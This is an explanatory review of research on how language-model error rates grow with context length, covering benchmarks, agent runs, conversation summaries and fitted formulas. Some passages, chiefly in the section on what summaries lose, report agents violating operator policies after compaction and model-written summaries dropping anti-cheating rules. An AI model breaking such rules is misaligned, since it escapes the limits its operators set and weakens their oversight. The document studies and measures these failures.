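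Up to 128,000 tokens, most of the curves are roughly straight lines when the length axis is logarithmic. Each doubling of the input therefore lowers a model's score by about the same number of points, whether it goes from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens or from 64,000 to 128,000. The code test could distort this shape, because it starts at 32,000 tokens and many models score poorly on it. GPT-5.2 averaged about 72 on the other three application tests in this range and 41 on code, so adding the code test lowers its application average by seven or eight points even if length has no effect.

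GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 and one million tokens. Other models' scores fell sharply between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, with GLM-4.7 dropping from 30.1 to 7.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 66.4 to 54.4.

Some of these cliffs occur because the input did not fit in the model's context window. ATLAS ran every model at every length, and the test software cut out the middle of any input that was too long for the model. If a model accepts 200,000 tokens and the evidence is equally likely to be anywhere in a million-token input, the evidence has only a 20% chance of surviving the cut. Huang and colleagues warn that cliffs mix real weakness with this overflow, and they give the falls of GLM-4.7 and Claude Opus 4.5 as examples. The mean decay of 24.3% also includes both effects. A risk model needs no probability curve for overflow, because software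 can count the tokens and reject an input that is too long.

### Differences between tasks within one model

GLM-5 lost 80.6% of its question-answering score when the range of lengths grew to a million tokens, but its in-context learning score stayed the same. A workload factor would need two very different multipliers for this model at the same lengths.

Truncation does not fully explain the gap between retrieval and in-context learning. It could produce such a gap in a model with a short window, because removing the middle of a long list of labelled examples still leaves plenty to learn from, but removing the middle of a set of passages may remove the answer. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a million-token window, shows a similar gap. It lost 41.5% on retrieval and still scored 98.3 on in-context learning over the full range.

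Code scores declined little in nearly all models. Huang and colleagues suggest that code questions depend more on local structure, so distant text matters less. The scoring may also contribute, because part of the code test is multiple choice, and a model that has lost track of the software can still guess the right answer. The question-answering test credits an answer only if the model names every relevant passage, up to a set number.

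The models' ranking on one ability is also a poor predictor of their ranking on some others. At up to 128,000 tokens, most pairs of abilities had clear positive correlations, but the rank correlation between retrieval and code was only 0.07. Needle scores would therefore have been almost no help in choosing a model for code.

Reasoning models generally lost less than non-reasoning models. Eleven of the fifteen had a decay below 25%, while the non-reasoning models ranged from 19.8% to 60.5%. Huang and colleagues present this as a correlation, since the two groups also differ in many other ways. ATLAS includes three models with reasoning both on and off, which allows a closer comparison.

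| Model | Score to 128,000, reasoning on | Decay, reasoning on | Score to 128,000, reasoning off | Decay, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.0 | 23% | 63.1 | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.3 | 27% | 60.1 | 32% |
| GLM-5 | 64.3 | 31% | 49.5 | 25% |

Reasoning raised all three models' scores, and they kept some of that advantage across the full range of lengths. But with reasoning on, two of the three lost a larger share of their score as the context grew. Three comparisons are too few to be conclusive, though they don't support the idea that reasoning itself reduces the loss from longer contexts.

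Testing at 128,000 tokens alone ranks models much as testing at all eight lengths does, with a correlation of 0.977 between the two rankings. A single length is less useful for predicting how far a particular model's score will fall. GPT-5.2 ranked fourth up to 128,000 tokens but eighth over the full range, losing more than 15 points. Measuring the whole curve is expensive because the full benchmark uses about 1.7 billion tokens per model. At the $10 per million input tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra, that comes to about $17,000, excluding output.

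### The 172-billion-token document study

ATLAS combines tests with different scoring rules, and some of its scores are not error rates. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026), who works at the company Kamiwaza AI, measured how often a model incorrectly answers questions about a set of business-style documents, which is closer to what a risk analyst needs. The study processed 172 billion tokens.

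The method uses software to fill document templates with invented facts from a database, so the correct answer to every question is known and no judge model is needed. Some questions concern a single document, and others require counting, adding or comparing across several. A third group concerns people or details that the documents do not contain. For these, the model should say that the information is missing, and any specific answer counts as a fabrication.

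Roig tested 35 open models with 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 of them also with 128,000, and 11 with 200,000. No model received more text than its context window allows, so the results avoid the overflow that complicates ATLAS. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures, which control how randomly it chooses its next token. The main results use the best temperature for each model and length, so ordinary users would probably see somewhat higher error rates.

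The 26 models lost a median of 10.4 percentage points of accuracy when the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. GLM 4.7 lost 3.2 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. Accuracy at 32,000 tokens did not predict the loss well. Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.7 had similar scores at that length, 84.8% and 86.4%, but scored 58.3% and 83.2% at 128,000 tokens.

The small Llama 3.2 1B was the only model that did not decline. It rose from 24.8% to 28.6%, which Roig considers likely to be noise. But its fabrication rate also fell from 47.5% to 28.3%, so it may have gained points by attempting fewer of the questions that have no answer.

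The next table shows six of the 11 models with results at all three lengths. The "straight line" column projects each model's score at 200,000 tokens from its change between 32,000 and 128,000, assuming that each doubling of length lowers the score by the same number of points.

| Model | 32,000 | 128,000 | 200,000, straight line | 200,000, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 85.9% | 82.7% |
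| Qwen3 235B | 90.2% | 79.9% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5% | 63.9% | 56.6% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 79.4% | 59.6% | 53.2% | 51.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 57.1% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 37.7% |

The line comes within seven points for four of these models but misses by 25 points for GLM 4.7 and by 46 for GLM 4.6. GLM 4.7's first two measurements gave no sign of the drop at the third, since it had lost less between them than any other model that declined. GLM 4.7 also had the steepest drop in ATLAS, where overflow probably contributed. Roig's result shows that it can lose much of its accuracy inside its window as well.

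For overall accuracy, Roig's data largely support the first condition for a workload factor, that errors rise monotonically with length. Accuracy fell in 25 of 26 models between the first two lengths, and in all 11 models with data for both of the last two. The data cover only three lengths, so they would not show any reversals between them.

### Fabrication and endless repetition

Fabrication rates change less regularly with length. With each model at the temperature that minimised its fabrication rate, the rate rose in 19 of the 26 models between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and fell in seven, though some of the changes were small. GLM 4.7's rate fell from 16.3% at 32,000 tokens to 10.4% at 128,000, then rose to 46.7% at 200,000. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7.0% to 13.8% and then to 69.5% over the same lengths.

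Roig reports that the lowest fabrication rate of any model was 1.2% at 32,000 tokens, 3.2% at 128,000 and over 10% at 200,000. These figures overstate the effect of length in the best models because they come from different models. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate at the two shorter lengths but was not among the 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens. Qwen3 Next 80B, which had the lowest rate at 200,000, fabricated 7.0% of the time at 32,000 tokens, 8.0% at 128,000 and 10.3% at 200,000.

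How well a model found facts did not predict how often it made them up. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air answered 91% of the single-document questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90%, but their lowest fabrication rates were 3.4% and 49.5%. Most needle tests include only questions that have an answer, so they would score the two models about the same.

Accuracy fell fastest on questions that combine several documents. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B dropped from 93.1% to 60.7% on these questions and from 92.9% to 81.7% on single-document questions. But a longer input contains more documents, so questions that combine them also involve more facts, as in the example of counting contracts. The single-document result better shows how length affects a fixed task, though longer inputs also add distractors to those questions.

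Some answers failed because the model repeated itself endlessly. This was rare at 32,000 tokens in most models but noticeable in longer inputs, especially at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token and so cannot break out of a loop. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.6 reached the output limit on 4.6% of questions with a temperature of zero and on 0.14% with a temperature of one. Like the missing option numbers in the padding tests, these failures belong in a risk model as a separate event, and the operator can make them less frequent by raising the temperature.

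Roig also designed the test method, and no independent team has repeated the study with a different method. The study leaves out the commercial models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and much of the published evidence on how those models handle their longest inputs comes from their developers.

### Developers' own long-context scores

Developers usually publish such scores in a launch announcement or a system card, a document that describes a new model's tests and risks. The most common test is MRCR, which has several versions. R&D World notes that Google moved to a harder variant with eight needles, so older scores are difficult to compare with newer ones. The table includes only scores reported for version 2 with eight needles, except for the earliest Claude model, where the source specifies version 2 but not the number of needles. The developers reported all of these scores themselves.

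| Model | About 256,000 tokens or somewhat more | Up to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier Claude model | – | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

The OpenAI figures come from the company's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Those for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, as reported by All Things How. The earliest score comes from Aigazine, which does not name the model. The model is probably Claude Sonnet 4.5, since The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 was the first Opus model with a million-token context window.

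Even when the versions match, the rows are only roughly comparable. OpenAI groups its inputs into ranges, 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 512,000 to a million, while the Claude scores are labeled 256,000 and one million. OpenAI also reports each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort. Settings affect the scores too. Aigazine lists 78.3% for Opus 4.6 at a million tokens in one setup and 76.0% in another. None of these scores can be compared with ATLAS's retrieval scores, because ATLAS counts only exact matches.

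MRCR's usual scores also can't be read directly as error probabilities. A score of 78% may mean that the model reproduced 78% of the passages perfectly and produced nothing usable for the rest, or that every answer had some words wrong. For a lawyer who needs an exact clause, the second model would fail every time.

Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of a new version with a worse length curve than its predecessor. It was better at programming than Opus 4.6, but its score at a million tokens was less than half as high. CodingFleet, a vendor's blog, reports that Anthropic attributes the drop to the model declining to answer when information is missing instead of inventing it. In MRCR, though, the requested passage is in the input, so declining is still a failure. If the explanation is right, users can notice Opus 4.7's failures more easily. Either way, an analyst who had measured Opus 4.6 could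 not have applied the result to Opus 4.7.

GPT-6 Astra's scores suggest the opposite. Based on them, the developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI might have overcome one of the lasting problems with long inputs. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is large, but if OpenAI used about 100 items per length, as ATLAS does for MRCR, even a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%.

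Near-perfect scores on the simple needle test concealed losses on other tasks, and the same may also be becoming true of MRCR. OpenAI's announcement gives no other long-context results for Astra, and ATLAS, which tested GPT-5.5, predates Astra. It is therefore still unknown whether Astra's curve is equally flat for counting, code or questions without an answer.

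## Evidence from long conversations and agent runs

In nearly all the tests described so far, the experimenter wrote the input and the model answered it once. Chroma's test on chat histories also gave the models a finished history to read. In real conversations and agent runs, the model writes much of its own input. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model requests an action, such as a search or a change to a file. The software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model then chooses its next action. The tasks in *AgencyBench* (2026), a test of agents, take an average of a million tokens and 90 tool uses.

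Each turn adds the model's own words, tool output and sometimes a user's correction to the context. Context length, progress through the task and the number of earlier mistakes therefore rise together, and any of them could cause a failure late in a run.

### The same task at once or in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a user reveals a task gradually. They split instructions from existing benchmarks into short pieces. One maths problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first piece asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later pieces give the number of snowballs he needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. A small model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

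The six tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, tool calls, summaries and table captions, and solving maths problems. The team ran 15 models ten times on each of about 100 instructions per task. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) report in the revised paper that a model could answer at every turn and received credit for its best answer, which favoured the conversations over the single prompts.

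Averaged over tasks and models, scores were still 39% lower in relative terms when the instructions came in pieces. Four of the tasks have answers that are either right or wrong, so their scores can be converted into error rates. The table shows accuracy with the instructions given whole and in pieces, with the error multiplier in brackets.

| Model | Python | Database queries | Tool calls | Maths |
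|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.4% → 21.7% (1.1) | 64.1% → 25.9% (2.1) | 82.9% → 45.5% (3.2) | 63.9% → 37.4% (1.7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0% → 65.6% (1.6) | 93.9% → 34.9% (11) | 95.4% → 33.3% (15) | 85.4% → 70.0% (2.1) |
| o3 | 86.4% → 53.0% (3.5) | 92.0% → 35.4% (8.1) | 89.8% → 60.2% (3.9) | 81.6% → 63.1% (2.0) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% → 70.9% (49) | 92.1% → 31.5% (8.7) | 97.0% → 47.5% (18) | 95.5% → 67.3% (7.3) |
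| GPT-4.1 | 96.6% → 72.6% (8.1) | 93.0% → 46.0% (7.7) | 94.7% → 62.9% (7.0) | 91.7% → 70.7% (3.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4% → 68.1% (12) | 97.3% → 43.8% (21) | 97.8% → 36.3% (29) | 90.2% → 64.3% (3.6) |

Many of these multipliers are larger than those from padding a problem with thousands of tokens of filler, even though the conversations were short. Every task needed fewer than 20,000 tokens, and all but the summaries typically fit within 8,000. The rewording wasn't the main cause either, since the models kept 95.1% of their original score on average when they received all the pieces as a list in one prompt.

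The earlier turns make the models' answers worse. In one variant, after revealing the last piece, the user told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong, restated all the pieces as a list and asked for another answer. This reminder improved the models' answers, but they were still worse than when the list was the whole prompt. The list contained the same information in both cases, so the difference must come from the conversation before it. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to propose a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their earlier attempts. The models also gave more weight to the first and last turns than to those in between.

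### Lost ability and increased variability

The team also split the performance loss into two parts. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of a model's scores over ten runs of the same instruction, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When models received the instruction in pieces instead of all at once, ability fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%.

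On the right-or-wrong tasks, part of this contrast comes from how ability and unreliability are measured. If a model's chance of solving a problem fell from 95% to 65% in every run, at least two of ten runs would almost certainly still succeed, so measured ability would stay at 100 and the whole loss would count as unreliability. The results do show that models often fail a problem in one run and solve it in another, so starting a new conversation is worth trying. Laban and colleagues recommend first asking the model to consolidate all the requirements into one instruction for the new conversation.

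Other remedies helped less. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn improved results by 15–20%, and warning the model that the instruction might be incomplete added about 1%. Setting the temperature to zero still left a gap of about 30 points between good and bad runs. The performance of the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as that of the other models.

The team has since tested newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The Decoder describes the 33% loss as measured against prompts that list all the pieces at once, whereas the 39% loss was measured against the original instruction. Measured against the list, the 2025 loss would have been about 36%, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

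These conversations were simulated, and each one eventually gave the model everything it needed. Real users may change their minds or leave something out, so Laban and colleagues expect larger losses in practice, but they have not measured them.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A wrong answer stays in the context, where it can influence later answers. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated this influence from the effect of a longer history. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At each turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first step right.

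Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would lower that chance to about 50%. But accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to a total that was already wrong.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which they attribute to context length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they made more of the earlier answers wrong. Context length was the same in each case, so the errors caused the additional loss.

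Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them perform worse. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were unaffected by these errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns. Keeping only the most recent turns also helped models without reasoning, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on older information.

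Reasoning protected models in this experiment but not in Laban and colleagues' conversations, perhaps because the tasks differ. A model adding numbers has everything it needs at each turn and can work out the next step afresh, whereas a model given only part of an instruction has to guess the rest or ask for it. The reasoning models in those conversations also gave answers that were 33% longer on average, which left more room for assumptions.

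Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent tests. They judged that about 20% of failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled this pattern, with agents repeating an earlier mistake. These shares are rough, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't do the step at all.

If errors make further errors more likely, the steps of a run are not independent. Two runs of equal length can have different chances of an error at the next step because one already contains a mistake.

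### Errors saved in the work itself

Starting a new session removes earlier errors from the context but not from the files the model has edited. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) used a new session for every edit. Its test, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents, such as accounting ledgers and subtitles, from 52 fields. The model makes a change, for instance splitting a ledger into one file per expense category, and then tries to reverse it in another session. Software compares the content of the result with that of the original, which a perfect model would restore exactly. The next pair of edits starts from that result, including any errors.

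After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 80.9% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. The average loss across 19 models was 50%. Early scores did not predict later ones well. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits (91.5% and 91.1%), but after 20 edits GPT-5 had fallen to 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1%.

A few large errors, each lowering the score by at least 10 points, accounted for about 80% of the total loss. GPT-5.4 had made such an error in 13.9% of runs by the second edit and in 55.2% by the twentieth. If every pair of edits had carried the same independent risk of 13.9%, the figure after ten pairs would have been 78%. A likely reason for the lower figure is that some documents are much easier to damage than others. The fragile ones are damaged first, so the average risk among the remaining documents falls over time.

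After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 had lost 8.6% of the content of 1,000-token documents and 40.1% of the content of 10,000-token documents, or 4.7 times as much. After two edits, the ratio was already 3.7. The paper describes the effects of document size and number of edits as multiplying each other, and the similar ratios roughly support this, although the early measurements are noisy. A longer document also gives the model more to sort and rewrite, so the ratio doesn't measure the effect of context length alone.

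Related but unnecessary documents did less harm. They multiplied GPT-5.4's loss by 1.1 after two edits and by 1.3 after 20.

### Agent runs in larger environments

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) kept an agent's instructions the same and enlarged the material it had to work with. In one task, the agent collects exam dates from a course website and emails and enters them into a spreadsheet. The researchers varied the number of courses, announcements and emails so that their full text ranged from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Software checked the finished spreadsheet, and a run counted as a success only if everything was right. Each model did 75 runs at each length, across 15 tasks.

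| Model | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | Error multiplier, 8,000 to 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% | 4.2 |

Claude's multiplier is high partly because it failed only three runs at the shortest length. Its runs at 128,000 averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its 200,000-token window, so the software had to cut older text. DeepSeek's runs also exceeded its window. On average, GPT-5.2's and Gemini's runs were shorter than their windows. These two models have the same multiplier, although their odds ratios are 4.1 and 6.6.

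Lengthening the context in this design also adds work, as in many of the benchmark sweeps, although Zeng and colleagues describe the task as fixed. An agent with more courses has to find and enter more exams, and a single wrong row fails the run.

The agents also controlled how much they read. Most models stopped making more tool calls once the material exceeded about 96,000 tokens. Gemini's runs at 128,000 tokens averaged only 101,000 in total, which suggests that it often did not read everything. In one failed run, an agent looked at the first 100 products of a shop with more than 200, found none that qualified and stopped. In other runs, agents ignored an instruction to keep the column names, or found a vibration reading of 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46.

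### What summaries and resets recover

Agent software often shortens the history before it fills the context window. In a common method called compaction, a model summarises the history and the summary replaces it. According to *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), compaction usually starts when the history reaches a set fraction of the window. Software can also delete old tool outputs or keep only the most recent turns.

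Methods for managing long histories vary widely in how much they help. In LOCA-bench at 128,000 tokens, summarising changed the success rates of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 by at most 2.7 points in either direction, or two runs out of 75. Letting the models write code that called the tools and returned only the final result raised success rates by 9 to 13 points. On the same benchmark, *Beyond Memory* (2026) tested a different compression method and found that success fell more slowly as length increased than it did with the full history. The paper's own method keeps an updated record of the current situation and the remaining requirements. Its success rate stayed broadly stable from 96,000 to 256,000 tokens, and at 256,000 it was 11 to 16 points higher than that of the best alternative.

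Summaries helped most clearly in *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), which tested an agent that filled in expense reports. The agent completed 71.0% of the reports with the full history, 79.0% when the software kept only the last five tool calls, and 91.6% when the software also added a short summary of earlier progress. The agent sometimes acted on outdated copies of a form when it had the full history. When it had only the recent calls, it sometimes stopped too early, apparently because it had no record of its progress. The test had only 50 tasks, all of one kind.

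In *ERA* (2025), agents controlling simulated robots succeeded in only 2–3% of tasks when they had no history. They did better with one step of history and their own summary than with three to five steps and no summary.

Even so, discarding most of the history can be better than keeping it. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026) explains this as a retry. If attempt j fails with probability qⱼ, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

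P = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_K.

If each attempt has a 40% chance of failing, at least one of three attempts succeeds 93.6% of the time. A reset helps if the old history was steering the agent towards a wrong solution, but it loses any facts that the agent needs to combine from different parts of the run. The formula also assumes that the agent or its software recognises a failed attempt, because a plausible wrong answer ends the run.

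### What summaries lose

Summaries tend to preserve what the user wants built better than how the user wants the agent to behave. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real programming sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints before the software summarised the history. About 81% of the constraints survived, but instructions about how to work and what not to do disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of the product. An agent can recover a lost description from the files it has already written, but it can't recover a rule against editing a certain folder that way.

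The same paper looked at ProgramBench, a programming test with three rules against cheating. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted 2.73 of the three rules on average, even though the summary prompt asked the model to keep the user's constraints. A benchmark that checks only the finished program would not detect these omissions.

*Governance Decay* (2026) measured how often agents violate a policy after their context is summarized. No model violated the policy when it was in the full context. After one summary, agents violated it in 30% of cases overall, and in up to 59% for the worst models. One model, GLM, committed no violations with an unshortened context of 5,900 tokens, but violated the policy in 60% of cases when the summary left it out. The violations stopped when the researchers put the policy back, which shows that the missing text caused them. The unshortened control is weak evidence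 about the effect of length, though, because 5,900 tokens is short for an agent run.

The model that writes the summary can affect compliance more than the one that acts on it. GLM seemed robust when it used its own summaries, but violated the policy in 53% of cases when it used summaries by DeepSeek. An analyst would therefore have to assess the two models together. Violations also rose much more for rules specific to one organisation (50 points) than for general safety norms that models learn in training (6 points). Operators can remove this source of error for rules they know in advance by copying those rules into the context after every summary, which takes few tokens.

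Repeated summaries make agents less consistent. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) ran each task three times and progressively lowered the size at which the history was summarized. As that size decreased, the share of tasks the agent solved all three times fell faster than the share it solved at least once. As in Laban and colleagues' conversations, the agent could often still do the task, but less reliably.

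### What records of deployed use cannot show

Instead of running experiments, a company could compare the failure rates of short and long runs in its own logs. This would probably overstate the effect of length, because harder tasks take longer. For example, if 2% of easy tasks and 30% of hard tasks fail regardless of run length, and hard tasks usually need longer runs, then long runs will fail more often even though length has no effect.

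| Tasks | Short runs | Failures | Long runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 18 | 100 | 2 |
| Hard | 200 | 60 | 800 | 240 |
| All | 1,100 | 78 (7.1%) | 900 | 242 (26.9%) |

The logs would show an error multiplier of 3.8 even though length has no effect on any task. Comparing runs within one task category reduces the problem, but difficulty varies within categories too.

Failures can also make runs longer. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents, describes a faulty setting that made 98.3% of attempts at a full summary fail. The agents lost track of finished work and repeated it, so the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. From the logs alone, an analyst might have blamed the extra turns for failures caused by the lost history.

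The apparent link between run length and failure also depends partly on how failure is defined and which kind is more common. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) distinguishes agents that give up within ten steps, whose runs are always short, from agents that reach the step limit without an answer, whose runs are always long. Because summaries shorten the context while a run continues, the context can contain few tokens when an agent fails, even after a very long run.

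Experimenters can avoid these problems by starting several runs from the same point. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When to Forget*, saved the state of an agent's environment partway through a task, then continued from there with a block of earlier failures kept, shortened or removed. The task and prior progress are identical, so any difference in success comes from the context or from chance. With the model Hunyuan-A13B, their method changed the history at 43.24% of the saved points, and 91.89% of runs succeeded, the same as with the full history. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 37 points, which is too few to rule out a difference of several percentage points.

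## Formulas for how error grows with length

Nobody can test a model at every context length its users might reach. A formula would let an analyst estimate error rates at lengths between those tested, and perhaps beyond the longest one.

Comparing formulas requires a table with a score at every length. In *ATLAS*, Huang and colleagues plot scores against length for 26 recent models, but their tables list averages over ranges of lengths. *RULER* gives scores at six lengths for its question-answering tasks, in which longer inputs contain more irrelevant documents. GPT-4 scored 79.0, 78.0, 76.0, 68.0, 61.6 and 59.0 as the input repeatedly doubled from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, so its error rate rose from 21% to 41%. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but its curve is smooth and the inputs fit in its context window.

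### A constant chance of error per token

The best-known formula comes from an argument about long outputs that Yann LeCun popularised in 2023. If each token has the same chance e of being wrong, errors are independent and the model never corrects one, the chance that n tokens are all right is

S = (1 − e)^n.

With e = 1%, a 100-token answer is fully correct 37% of the time. The formula applies to context length only if n is the number of input tokens, each with a small chance of causing an error. It then has the same form as the best-of-n formula for distractors, and while errors are rare, doubling the input roughly doubles the error rate.

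GPT-4's errors grew far more slowly than a constant chance of error per token would predict. At a constant chance, its 21% error rate at 4,000 tokens would rise to 85% at 32,000 and 99.9% at 128,000. Qwen3-4B, a newer model, shows a similar pattern. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation*, it failed 14.8% of QA-1 questions at 4,000 tokens and 24.6% at 32,000, where the formula predicts 72%.

This test is somewhat unfair because it attributes every error at 4,000 tokens to length, including errors on questions GPT-4 would have missed anyway. Multiplying the formula by a constant A to account for those errors gives S = A(1 − e)^n. The best fit to GPT-4's scores then has an e of about 2.4 per million tokens and is off by at most 4.5 percentage points.

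The formula could also hold for each question and still fail for the average. If e varies between questions according to a gamma distribution, a common curve with a long right tail, average success is approximately

S = (1 + n/b)^(−a),

where a and b describe the spread. This falls much more slowly than (1 − e)^n, because the most fragile questions fail first and the sturdy ones remain. An average curve therefore cannot show which mechanism produced it.

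### A few risky tokens

In the answer "The notice period is 90 days", nearly all the risk is in the number. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build a formula on this observation. They divide the n tokens of an output into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge, and the rest, which grammar and nearby text largely determine:

S = (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k).

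They assume that e_non approaches zero as context accumulates, so only the first factor remains. The result depends on how k grows with n. If k levels off, so does the chance of success. If k grows with the square root of n, the chance of success falls more slowly than it would with a constant chance of error per token. If k = a × ln(n), the chance of success follows a power law, S = n^(−c), with c = −a × ln(1 − e_key).

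The next table applies two of these cases to GPT-4 and gives error rates. As before, n is the number of input tokens, and the constants come only from the score at 4,000 tokens.

| Length | Measured | Constant chance per token | k grows as √n | k grows as ln(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 21.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| 8,000 | 22.0% | 37.6% | 28.3% | 22.5% |
| 16,000 | 24.0% | 61.0% | 37.6% | 24.0% |
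| 32,000 | 32.0% | 84.8% | 48.7% | 25.5% |
| 64,000 | 38.4% | 97.7% | 61.0% | 27.0% |
| 128,000 | 41.0% | 99.9% | 73.6% | 28.4% |

The logarithmic case is almost exact up to 16,000 tokens and then predicts too few errors. The square-root case predicts too many throughout.

The evidence for slow growth in k is weak. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share is fixed, k grows in proportion to n, and the chance of a correct answer again falls exponentially with length. With a 1% error rate on key tokens, a 1,000-token answer would be right 40% of the time and a 10,000-token answer 0.01% of the time. They also argue that k must be bounded because another team compressed contexts by 99% with little loss of accuracy, but the remaining 1% also grows with the input. They acknowledge that they based their curves on supporting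 evidence rather than fitting them to data.

The assumption about e_non matters too. An error rate of one in a million on the "safe" tokens would make about 10% of 100,000-token outputs wrong.

If a user adds filler to a fixed question, the number of key decisions in the answer stays the same, so the formula predicts no change in error. But Du and colleagues' padding experiments found large drops in performance in this situation. The formula can fit these results only if e_key rises with context length.

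A risk analyst could use the error rate per key decision, e_key, to estimate how much a longer input multiplies a task's failure rate. Suppose the longer input raises e_key from 0.1% to 0.2%. A task with one key decision then fails twice as often, and a task with ten fails 2.0% of the time instead of 1.0%, which is almost the same multiplier. The multiplier shrinks substantially only when failures are common. With 1,000 key decisions, the failure rate rises from 63% to 86%, a multiplier of 1.4. Tasks with different numbers of decisions could share a multiplier if length affected each decision in the same way, but the experiments on distractors and position suggest that it doesn't.

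Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, refine the formula by assuming that only a fraction β of the k key tokens are hard. Failures then depend mainly on the number of hard decisions, βk. They re-examine five papers that others cite as evidence of exponential decay and conclude that in each, accuracy fell as something other than token count grew, such as the number of facts to combine.

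One of the five tested GPT-4 on multiplication. The model correctly multiplied 59% of pairs of three-digit numbers and 4% of pairs of four-digit numbers. A three-digit pair requires nine partial products, and a four-digit pair requires 16. If every partial product had the same chance of error, accuracy would have fallen from 59% to about 39%, so the actual drop was steeper than exponential. Arbuzov and colleagues accept that reliability remains difficult to achieve on tasks where the number of hard decisions grows with length.

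The review does not show that length is harmless when the number of decisions stays fixed. One of the five papers, a test on whole novels, does not report results by length.

### A constant factor per doubling

A workload factor would be simplest to use if every doubling of the input multiplied the error rate by the same number r. With E₀ as the error rate at a reference length n₀, this gives

E = E₀ × r^D, where D = log₂(n / n₀).

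The formula is not based on any assumed mechanism. It is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales for both error and length. The next table gives the measured multiplier in error for each doubling of length. The scores for GPT-4 and the Llama models are from RULER's question-answering tasks. Those for Phi-3 medium, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, cover all 13 RULER tasks, as reprinted in *Jamba-1.5* (2024), a paper on another family of models.

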